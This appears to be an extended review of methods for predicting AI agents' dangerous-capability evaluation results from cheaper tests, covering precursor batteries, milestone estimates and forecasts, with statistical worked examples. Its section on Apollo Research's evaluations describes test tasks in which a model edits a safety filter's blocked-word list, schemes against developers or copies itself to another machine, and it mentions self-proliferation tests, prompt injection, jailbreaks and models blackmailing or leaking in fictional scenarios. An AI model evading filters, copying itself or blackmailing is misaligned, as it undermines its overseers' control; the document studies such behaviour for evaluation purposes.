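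Scaffolds still clearly affected the scores in the matrix. With Terminus-2 alone, one factor explained 73.7% of the variation. With both Terminus-2 and developers' own scaffolds, the first factor explained 67.1% and a second explained another 10.1%. The second factor separated the agents in Terminus-2 from those in developers' own scaffolds, with no overlap. So evaluators should run the battery with the scaffold they would use on the target test, or they will have to guess how the change of scaffold affects scores.

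The errors varied enormously between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalFix | Repairing short programs | 0.4 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | 3.0 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing software vulnerabilities | 10.2 |
| LAB-Bench | Reading figures from biology papers | 16.8 |
| FinanceAgent | Financial research | 20.2 |
| ResearchCodeBench | Writing code for methods in AI papers | 22.1 |

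The low error on StrongReject means little, because the average score was 0.92, which leaves little room for large errors. The high errors on CyberGym, LAB-Bench and ResearchCodeBench are more worrying, because these tests come from three of the fields where evaluators look for dangerous capabilities. None of the three measures whether an agent could cause serious harm, but they come closer than a mathematics test does.

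Noise explains part of the error on CyberGym, where the agents attempted only ten tasks. With thirty attempts, the standard error can be as high as 9 points, which alone would produce a median error of about 6 points. Noise can't explain much of the error on ResearchCodeBench, which has 212 tasks.

ResearchCodeBench also shows how different the two kinds of prediction are. Its three most representative tasks ranked the 16 agents almost as the full benchmark did (ρ = 0.95), though this figure is somewhat too high because Shi and colleagues chose the tasks using the same agents. Still, the benchmark seems to measure something consistent that the other benchmarks mostly miss, so you could run fewer of its tasks but couldn't safely use other benchmarks in its place.

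The same problem came up when they looked for a set of benchmarks that covers the rest. They chose 12, and every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them. But the 12 included ResearchCodeBench, LAB-Bench and CyberGym, so a battery built this way would include the tests that evaluators had hoped to skip.

### Short tests for long tasks

Another idea is to build inexpensive tests of the skills that long tasks depend on. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues proposed in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop) that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable performance on long tasks. They wrote programs that generate simple tests of these skills and compared agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark.

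A simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One of the short tests takes about 10 steps, yet its results correlated strongly with those of many tests that take hundreds. A precursor evaluation that short would be very useful if the correlation held for dangerous tasks, but the researchers did not test this.

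The precision of the 0.95 correlation depends on the number of models, which the abstract doesn't give. With five models, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.42 to above 0.99. With 20, it would run from 0.88 to 0.98. The best of several candidate tests will also tend to look more predictive than it is. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary and want to test more models on more tasks. Their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct, but only within large error bars.

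A simple model of long tasks shows why a strong correlation can come with such wide error bars. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability qⁿ. An agent that succeeds on 90% of 10-step tasks would then succeed on 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of 100-step tasks.

Now suppose the 90% comes from 100 runs of the short test. Its 95% confidence interval is about 84% to 96%, which gives a predicted score of 17% to 66% on the long test. The short test may rank agents very well, but small errors in its score become large errors in the predicted score. This model also does not account for real agents' ability to notice and correct mistakes.

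Research at AISI gives some support to the idea that a long task is a chain of steps. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) analysed data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The paper treated each long task as a sequence of steps and added up the surprisal of success at each step, −log q, which is equivalent to multiplying the success probabilities q. This model reproduced the pattern of correlations between AI models but did not settle how the tasks are structured, which evaluators need to understand to choose a battery.

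### Predicting from the content of a test

All these methods need earlier results on the target test. If nobody has taken it, evaluators can try to estimate how difficult its tasks are from what they contain. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this for coding agents. They give the model and the scaffold separate abilities and predict the chance of success on a task as

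P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ + θₛ − β)))

where θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's ability and β is the task's difficulty. If the model's ability is 1.0, the scaffold's is 0.3 and the difficulty is 1.8, the agent has a 38% chance. A scaffold with an ability of 0.8 would raise that to 50%.

The method first estimates abilities and task difficulties from results on existing benchmarks. A language model then grades each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy the work is to check. Using the existing tasks, the method fits a linear formula that predicts difficulty from these grades, then applies it to new tasks. Another version replaces the grades with a list of numbers representing the task's text.

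The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table includes GSO, which tests whether agents can make software run faster. Its "upper limit" comes from the same kind of statistical model fitted to all the results, including those to be predicted.

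| What is new | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Best prediction | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pairing of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Some of the tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Some of the tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

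The method predicts results for a new pairing of model and scaffold very well, as long as both have appeared in other agents. It can't handle a model or scaffold that is missing from its data, so it needs some results from a new frontier model before it can predict others.

Predictions for an entire new benchmark beat the baseline but close less than 40% of the gap to the upper limit. Ge and colleagues call them a coarse first estimate. The test was also fairly easy, because the method learned from three coding benchmarks and predicted a fourth, and two of the four, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, have nearly the same format. Predicting results on a simulated network attack from coding benchmarks would be a much larger extrapolation.

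AUC also does not detect the error that matters most for a safety decision. Suppose every task in the new test is 2 units harder than predicted. The method would still put the tasks and agents in the same order, so its AUC would not change. But an agent with a predicted success rate of 50% on a typical task would actually succeed only 12% of the time. An AUC of 0.7 or even 0.9 is therefore no evidence that the predicted score is right.

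The builders of a test have useful information that the agents don't. On SWE-bench Verified, grades based only on the problem statement gave an AUC of 0.786 for new tasks. Adding the reference solution, the state of the code and the tests that check the work raised it to 0.845. The builders of a simulated company network know the intended attack route and could describe it in the same way, but nobody has shown that this would predict how agents perform in that network.

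The formula assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models to work with particular scaffolds. On Harbor-Index, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 15.9% of tasks with Terminus-2 and 20.7% with Anthropic's Claude Code, but Kimi K2.6 solved 8.5% with Terminus-2 and only 6.1% with Claude Code. The differences are only four tasks and two tasks, so they may be due to chance.

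*Scales++* also uses the content of questions, but to estimate a new model's full score on a test from its answers to selected questions. It clusters the questions by their rated demands and needs no earlier models' results on the test. Its final estimate is a weighted average of two separate estimates. One weights each answer by the size of its cluster. The other predicts the model's results on the remaining questions from how its success falls as each demand rises.

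On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 143 of the 28,659 questions predicted the overall scores of the 95 newest models in the data with a mean error of 2.9 points. The paper reports that this is 63% better than random choice, which would put the random error at nearly 8 points. That seems far too high, because the average of 143 randomly drawn questions should typically miss the average of all the questions by no more than about 3.3 points. The random baseline may have been measured against a different total, such as one that weights the leaderboard's six benchmarks equally. Either way, the advantage over a sensible random sample is probably small.

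The ratings also have to capture whatever makes a question hard for a model, and sometimes they don't. On school science questions, predictions from the ratings had a mean error of 11.1 points, compared with 5.1 for a method based on earlier models' answers. On factual knowledge, the ratings did better, with an error of 2.4 points compared with 3.5. The science benchmark is small, and some of its samples had only a handful of questions, so its exact figures are unreliable. All of these are short questions, whereas a network attack is one long task with dozens of dependent steps, and it isn't clear what a subset of it would be.

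### Running a few old agents first

Instead of guessing from content, evaluators can run some older agents on the new test. The old agents already have battery scores, so each run adds a point to the relation between the battery and the test. If that relation is a straight line, the standard error of a prediction is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sₓₓ)

where s is the typical distance of an agent from the line, n is the number of old agents, x is the new agent's battery score and x̄ is the old agents' average. Sₓₓ is the sum of their squared distances from that average. Suppose the old agents' battery scores are spread evenly from 20 to 80, the new agent scores 90, and s is 8 points.

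| Old agents run on the new test | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | ± 49 points |
| 10 | ± 23 points |
| 15 | ± 20 points |
| Unlimited | ± 16 points |

Using four agents barely helps, but using ten gives most of the possible gain. This fits Ndzomga's finding that five to ten full runs are enough to start shortening a benchmark, but about 15 are needed for stable results.

The old agents should also differ widely in ability. If the four had battery scores of 45, 48, 52 and 55, the standard error would rise from 11 points to 43, because the line's slope would be almost unknown. Including old or cheap models can widen the range, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI about a seventieth as much per attack run as Claude Opus did. But if the weaker agents all score zero, their results don't help estimate the slope among stronger agents, and only the expensive runs are informative.

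Predictions are better when they use both a new test's content and old agents' results on it. Suppose the content suggests that an old agent will solve half of the test's 20 tasks, but the agent solves only three. The tasks are then about 1.7 units harder than predicted. For a new agent whose ability is one unit higher, this correction lowers the predicted success rate from 73% to 33%. Because the correction is based on only 20 attempts, the new agent's success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The estimate also assumes that the old agent is typical. Using several old agents would reduce both problems.

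The battery can then start from an estimate of the agent's ability in the same way. Ge and colleagues held out 30 pairings of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, and first estimated each pairing's ability from how its model and scaffold had performed in other agents. This first estimate was as accurate as one based on about 10 random tasks alone. After roughly 40 tasks it made no difference, because the agent's own results outweighed it.

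## How well have dangerous-capability results been predicted from other tests?

No published study seems to have run the full procedure on dangerous-capability tests. The procedure is to estimate task similarity from many agents, choose a small battery, and predict new agents' scores on a test outside it. But researchers have tried parts of it, and some of their predictions can now be checked.

Even plain correlations between general benchmarks and tests of cyber or biology skills are hard to find. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that scores on very hard mathematics problems and on computer-use tasks are "quite correlated" with scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but gives no coefficient. Shi and colleagues' matrix includes a biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, but their predictions for it were poor.

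### Apollo Research's precursor tests

The most direct evidence is Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of developers or users. In May 2024, it built precursor evaluations for skills it thought scheming would require and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself. It later ran 22 models on both suites, 100 times per test, to find out whether the precursors would have given a useful warning.

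The precursor tests covered two skills, self-reasoning and theory of mind. In the self-reasoning tests, a model has to reason about its own situation. In one, it must write an email containing a certain word, but a safety filter garbles the word, so it has to notice the filter and edit the list of blocked words. In the theory-of-mind tests, it has to keep track of what somebody else knows. In one, it must use a doctor's email to order supplies for a party that will reveal a baby's sex, without letting the user find out the sex beforehand. In the scheming tests, the model has a goal and discovers that its developers or users want something else. The tests measure whether it then deceives or undermines them, for instance by copying itself to another machine.

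Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differed in how many hints the model received. In the easy version of the filter task, the instructions explained the filter and named the file containing the blocked words. The medium version suggested printing the phrase and looking for clues, and the hard version had no hints.

Apollo Research first compared both suites with a published index of general capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursors, which was statistically significant, and 0.412 for the scheming tests, which was not. If all 22 models had an index score, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.60 to 0.92 for the precursors and −0.01 to 0.71 for the scheming tests.

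If the precursors and the scheming tests had only general capability in common, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with the capability index, 0.816 × 0.412 = 0.34, and the precursors would explain about 11% of the variance in scheming scores. The capability index explains 17% (0.412²) without running any precursors. So the precursors were worth running only if they also measured something more specific to scheming.

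Apollo Research found little sign that precursor scores predict scheming scores. It fitted straight lines to predict one from the other, both within each difficulty level and across levels, and describes the R² values as low. The easy precursors were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Even these results overstate how well the precursors would have worked in advance, because Apollo Research could see afterwards which combinations worked best, and an evaluator in May 2024 had no scheming scores to check against.

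It also tested whether the precursors could be used to warn of high scheming scores. At each difficulty level, it combined ten thresholds for the precursors with ten for the scheming tests and counted the misses (models below the precursor threshold but above the scheming one). Some pairs of thresholds had few misses, but often for almost trivial reasons. For example, no model scored above 0.32 on the precursors and above 0.85 on scheming, so that pair is of little use as a warning. Many pairs with a precursor threshold at least as high as the scheming threshold produced misses. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

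The hard precursors failed mainly because of how they were built. Solving them usually takes one unexpected insight, such as realising that something is altering the model's output. Even very capable models often don't check for that, so they score zero. An early-warning test has to be easier than the scheming tests it predicts, which was mostly true of the easy and medium precursors but not of the hard ones.

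Luck in individual runs explains little of this. With 100 runs, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a model with no successes very probably has a true rate below 3%. The small number of models and tasks is a bigger limitation, and Apollo Research warns against drawing broad conclusions from what it calls a research note. It also thinks both suites have flaws and that its scheming tests measure both ability and willingness, which would weaken their relation with any test of skill.

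Apollo Research chose its precursors by expert judgement before any scores existed, so the result is better evidence against trusting intuition about component skills than against choosing tests by their measured similarity. A search through a score matrix would probably have dropped the hard precursors because of the floor effect. But that search would have needed scheming scores, so it could not have given early warning about the models that supplied them. Apollo Research recommends testing the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

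### Do safety tests predict one another?

The mixture of ability and willingness also affects tests of harmful behaviour by agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. These benchmarks measure unsafe behaviour, or the ability to recognise it, rather than the capacity to cause a catastrophe. Most of the models completed three of them:

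- AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks with several steps
- InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads
- R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work

The three ranked the same 18 models differently. AgentHarm's safety score is 1 minus the average share of each harmful task that the agent completed, and it ignores whether the agent refused. An agent that tries to do harm and fails can therefore score as safe as one that refuses. The small model Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of the 18, at 0.89, but answered only 30% of GPQA's science questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%. Its high safety score may reflect inability rather than refusal, in which case a more capable model with the same tendency to refuse would do more harm.

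Wang and colleagues also show how a small set of models can mislead. With their first seven models, one of R-Judge's measures had a rank correlation of −0.64 with AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harm and avoiding it. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about what you would expect from unrelated tests. Many dangerous-capability tests have results for seven or fewer models.

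AgentHarm did agree with a test of whether jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) make a model answer forbidden questions. Their correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the relation is plausible because both tests score compliance with harmful requests. Short jailbreak prompts are also much cheaper to run than agent tasks. This agreement supports using one compliance test to help predict another, but a compliance test doesn't measure how much damage a model could do if it complied.

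Models with more general knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Apollo Research also found a positive correlation between capability and scheming. Assuming that more capable models behave better would have been wrong in both studies.

### Shorter versions of safety benchmarks

Predicting a safety benchmark's results from its own questions is much easier than predicting them from other tests. When Spagliardi and colleagues used item response theory to shorten six safety benchmarks, choosing questions carefully helped a lot on AIR-Bench 2024 and hurt on SafetyBench. Rank correlations with the full benchmark were just as mixed for three of the others.

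| Benchmark | Models | Questions used | Adaptive | Best fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team (adversarial dialogues) | 77 | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 77 | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (harmful requests) | 77 | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

AIR-Bench had results from 82 models, but SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio had results from only 29. Holding out ten of those models left 19 for estimating the properties of over a thousand questions.

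All these figures measure whether the short version puts models in the right order. Spagliardi and colleagues don't report how many points a predicted score is off by, so nobody could use the results to judge whether a model is above or below a safety threshold. They also didn't try to predict one benchmark from another, which they consider an ill-posed question for safety benchmarks because each targets a different kind of harm.

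Small differences between high safety scores can matter a lot. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. A model that scores 95.7% gives 43 unsafe responses per 1,000 prompts, while one that scores 99.9% gives one. With 51 random prompts, the less safe model would have about a one-in-ten chance of giving no unsafe responses. Item response theory has an advantage over random selection because it can separate such models by picking the prompts most likely to expose a difference.

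### From the parts of a task to the whole

Evaluators can also try to predict a long task from its own stages. Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind did this for several dangerous-capability tests, including tests of self-proliferation, where an agent tries to sustain or spread itself. They divided a task into milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and multiplied the success rates:

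P(whole task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 1 and 2) × …

Testing each milestone separately makes rare successes much easier to study. For example, if an agent passes each of a task's two milestones 5% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.25% of the time. In 100 full runs, there is a 78% chance of seeing no successes. If the agent instead attempts each milestone 100 times, which takes about the same amount of computing, the standard error of the estimated success rate for the whole task falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

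The method can also produce very low upper bounds on an agent's chance of success from very little data. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses one of the DeepMind tasks, which had four milestones. Two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance of completing the task. Given only ten failed attempts at the whole task, the same method would produce an upper bound of about 28%. The reported bound is so low almost entirely because the method assumes that an agent has to pass these four milestones, in this order, to succeed.

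Højmark and colleagues (2024), cited in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, found that estimates based on milestones can understate an agent's success rate on the whole task. They built ten harmless tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics, and ran most of them with GPT-4o. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were usually accurate. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low, and in seven of the ten tasks the measured success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. In one task, the agent got the right answer in 3 of 100 runs, but the estimate's upper bound was 0.3%.

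The agents had found routes that the milestones didn't cover. When a program has several bugs, for example, it usually doesn't matter which one you fix first, so a fixed order of milestones excludes most of the ways to succeed. A network that an attacker could enter by more than one route would cause the same problem.

The estimate also depends on the starting point for each milestone. In the task with the 0.3% bound, the estimated success rate was 0.1% when the second milestone started from the agent's own earlier work and 4.3% when it started from a human-written solution. The agent completed all milestones in order in 1% of full runs.

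If an agent never passed a milestone, the DeepMind researchers had an expert choose the next action from several that the agent proposed. They measured this help in bits, and each bit halved the estimated chance of success. But even choosing the agent's own top proposal counted as one bit, so adding ten trivial steps to a task, such as printing a line of text, would divide the estimate by at least 1,024 while hardly making the task harder. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, an agent completed one task in 20% of runs, but its estimated success rate rounded to zero.

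They concluded that only full, end-to-end runs were reliable enough for critical decisions. They still considered milestones useful for tasks with only one plausible route, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Because their experiments used harmless tasks, the results don't show how large the underestimate would be for a real attack. But an underestimate can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous agent.

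### Forecasts that can now be graded

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) gives forecasts for January 2026 on three agent benchmarks. Two are in fields that matter for dangerous capabilities. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench tests AI research engineering. The third, SWE-bench Verified, tests software repair.

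They made each forecast in two steps. They first extended a straight line through the best models' Elo ratings over time. An Elo rating is based on comparisons in which people choose the better of two models' answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × Elo + f)))

where e and f come from the scores of earlier models. The Elo rating works like a battery with a single test. In a back-test on six ordinary benchmarks and 38 models, the second step alone predicted later models' scores with a root-mean-square error of 8.0 points. A general factor calculated from the other benchmarks did somewhat better, with an error of 6.8 points.

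Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold and agents with the best available scaffolds. The table compares their forecasts with the end-of-2025 results, which Epoch AI compiled, and with the median forecast from a survey of 421 people interested in AI.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffold | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
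| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for ordinary software repair was about 6 points too high. The hacking forecast was 16 points too low, and the forecast for AI research, measured by RE-Bench, was too low by a score of 0.40. The RE-Bench comparison is a little unfair, because Pimpale and colleagues had no data from well-optimised scaffolds and warned that their forecast could be too low. The RE-Bench result also covers only five of the seven tasks.

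The Cybench forecast missed on timing too. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93%. Anthropic had skipped three of the 40 challenges for technical reasons and lack of time, so the model would have needed to solve those three about half the time to reach 90% on the full set. The interval came from refitting the curves to resampled data, which doesn't allow for a change in how developers build models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models, which were new at the time, might speed up progress.

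These errors could have come from the line predicting Elo from release date, the curve predicting Cybench scores from Elo, or both, so they don't show that one test is a poor guide to another. To find out, you would put the actual Elo rating of the model that scored 82% into the 2025 curve. If the curve gave about 82%, then only the Elo prediction was wrong. A battery would avoid the need to predict scores from release dates, because evaluators run it on the new model itself.

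Cybench is also losing its value as a predictor because models are approaching its maximum score. Anthropic reported a score of 82% for Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge Anthropic ran when given 30 attempts at each. But Anthropic says Opus 4.6 failed many of the company's hardest cyber tasks. Two future models could both score nearly 100% on Cybench and still differ greatly on those tasks, so a battery that includes Cybench would need regular replacement.

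The survey also asked about OpenAI's official risk levels for dangerous capabilities. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium in 2025, and a 65% chance that the model autonomy level would do the same. Both rose. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, from medium to high, although the median forecast for this was only 30%. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters doubted that models would give meaningful help to people without expertise. One event with a 30% forecast is weak evidence of poor judgement, but the reason for the mistake is informative because forecasters underestimated the effect on human users rather than a benchmark score.

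### How good does a proxy need to be?

Vaccaro and colleagues want to measure that effect on human users with safe proxy tasks, and propose a way to check them. Experts would rate every task on 18 scales, including the reasoning it takes, the subjects it involves, the resources it needs and the risks it carries. A formula would turn two tasks' ratings into a similarity score. A proxy would pass if it predicted results on other tasks whose similarity to it fell within a set range, for example with an R² above 0.25 on new data.

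An appendix gives a much lower bar, a correlation of 0.25 (an R² of 0.06). Either bar would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that agents' scores on the target and the proxy both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 points on the target. Suppose also that the agents in the top tenth on the target are dangerous, and that evaluators flag those in the top tenth on the proxy.

| Correlation | R² | Typical error | Dangerous agents missed |
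|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 points | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 19.4 points | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 17.3 points | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.7 points | 31% |

With an R² of 0.25, the proxy misses about two-thirds of the dangerous agents. Evaluators could lower the threshold for flagging an agent, but to miss only 5% of the dangerous ones they would have to flag about 72% of all agents, so they might as well run the target test on everyone. An R² of 0.25 is a reasonable minimum for deciding that a proxy deserves more research but far too low for deciding that a model is safe, especially since the proxy has to reach it only on tasks similar to itself and will probably do worse on the dangerous one.

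The proposal is also untested. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with a proxy task about making a harmless protein and a target task about acquiring materials that could be misused. They give the pair a similarity of 0.78 and calculate an 88% chance that the proxy is valid, using

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.75 − 1.59 × S))

The numbers in this formula are illustrative. They give a proxy with a similarity of zero a 68% chance of being valid, so real data would have to produce a very different curve. The similarity formula also needs revision, because doubling the weight on every scale halves the similarity of every pair of tasks.

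The validation also needs results on the target task, which is a harder problem because the most dangerous tasks have none. Researchers would have to fit the curve to pairs of safe tasks and then extrapolate to the dangerous ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, as a weighted sum:

uplift ≈ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

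Predicting the results of a human study from benchmark scores is close to using a battery, with the study as the target test, but hardly any data exist for it yet. In one Anthropic trial, people working on reconstructing a virus performed 1.32 times as well with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as without a model, 1.82 times as well with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5. With only three models, an equation using almost any three benchmarks would fit these ratios perfectly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with biology. Of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only one released its data. Fitting the equation properly would take the same trial with perhaps ten or more models, each with its own group of human participants.

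## When does similarity miss what a new test reveals?

Predictions from other tests can fail for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others. Most failures produce a wrong prediction. For example, evaluators might predict a score of 35 when the agent would score 60, and they would discover the mistake if they ran the test. Sometimes the predicted score is right but the test doesn't record the behaviour that turns out to matter, so a more accurate predictor wouldn't help.

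| Failure | What the evaluators lack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Floor effect | Differences between earlier agents on the target test | Wrong score |
| Stronger agent | Earlier agents of similar ability | Wrong score |
| Missing skill | A battery test for one of the skills the target requires | Wrong score |
| Training aimed at the battery | Earlier agents trained in the same way | Wrong score |
| Unwillingness | Separate measures of refusal and ability | Right score, wrong conclusion |
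| Group behaviour | Runs in which many agents can interact | Unmeasured behaviour |

The evidence is uneven. The main example of a floor effect comes from a real cyber evaluation, and the example of group behaviour from a real attack. The best measurements for stronger agents come from ordinary benchmarks, and the concern about training aimed at the battery rests mostly on argument.

### Floor effects

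Before April 2026, no model had finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack. A column that recorded only completion would have been all zeros. It couldn't have shown which tests were similar, and any prediction fitted to it would have been zero for the next model. Then Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Likewise, no model could solve AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

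Partial credit recovers some of the lost information. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished the network attack but completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser scale that groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one reached. On either scale, the earlier models' scores differ, so evaluators can at least calculate a correlation with other tests.

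Before Mythos Preview, AISI had given only six of the models in its comparison the full budget of 100 million tokens. Six models are too few to learn much from a correlation, since an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. Adding the two older models, which ran with only 10 million tokens, would mix two different measurements, because AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance keeps rising with the logarithm of the computing budget.

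The average number of steps is also a poor guide to how often runs finish. Mythos Preview's ten attempts covered about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not far above the average for Opus 4.6, so most of the difference between the two models came from the three complete runs. This would have surprised evaluators who expected models to progress smoothly from 16 steps towards 32. The share of runs that reach each milestone is more informative than the average because it shows where runs get stuck.

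Partial credit can't measure anything after the point where a model gets stuck. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the equipment. AISI therefore warns that the failure doesn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. Evaluators could start agents partway through, as Google DeepMind did with its milestones, though the result would then depend on the starting point they prepared. They could also use an easier version of the task, but it would have to be easy enough to avoid the floor effect that Apollo Research's hard precursor tests had.

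### Agents stronger than those in the data

A target test with plenty of variation can still be hard to predict for an agent that is better than every agent in the population. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much harder prediction is for such agents in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from its answers to 50 questions, using 19 ordinary benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each.

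In the easy version of the experiment, each method was fitted to a random three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest. In the hard version, each was fitted to the weakest half and tested on the strongest 30%. The table shows the mean absolute error, in points, for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
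|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression cut the error by more than a third when the new models resembled the earlier ones, but roughly tripled it when the new models were stronger. The plain average did about equally well in both cases because it doesn't use earlier models. Quadrupling the number of questions cut the plain average's error by more than half but barely helped the regression.

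One cause is probably an adjustment for luck. Suppose earlier models average 40% on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A score on 50 random questions has a standard error of about 7 points, or a variance of about 50. A model that scores 60% on the sample has probably been a bit lucky, so the best estimate multiplies its distance from the average by 100 / (100 + 50), or two-thirds, which gives 53%. This adjustment reduces the error for models from the same population, but it would give a much stronger model with a true score of 80% an average prediction of 67%, which is 13 points too low.

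That can't fully explain the error, because with 200 questions the same arithmetic gives only about 4 points, far less than the 11.1 that Zhang and colleagues found. A second likely cause is another floor effect, this time within the benchmark. If every earlier model failed a question, the regression gives that question no weight, so a new model gets no credit for solving it. Both causes make strong models look weaker than they are, which in a dangerous-capability evaluation would mean a missed capability rather than a false alarm.

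Zhang and colleagues also measured how alike two models are by comparing which questions they get right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that each get 80% of the questions right would agree on 68% of them by chance, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between chance and full agreement. For nearly every method except the plain average, prediction errors tended to be larger for models less similar to the earlier ones. The relation was modest. For the simple regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

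The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), uses earlier models more cautiously. It first learns, from the sampled questions, to predict the new model's result on a question from how the earlier models did on it. It then uses those predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimate = sample score + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the sample)

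where n is the number of questions in the sample and N the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 60% right on 50 questions out of 1,000, and the predictions average 58% on the sample and 52% on the other 950. The sample was probably easy, so the estimate falls to 60 + 0.95 × (52 − 58) = 54.3%. If the predictions are worthless, the two averages should be nearly equal and the estimate stays close to the sample score. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for stronger models, but it reduced the error by only 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

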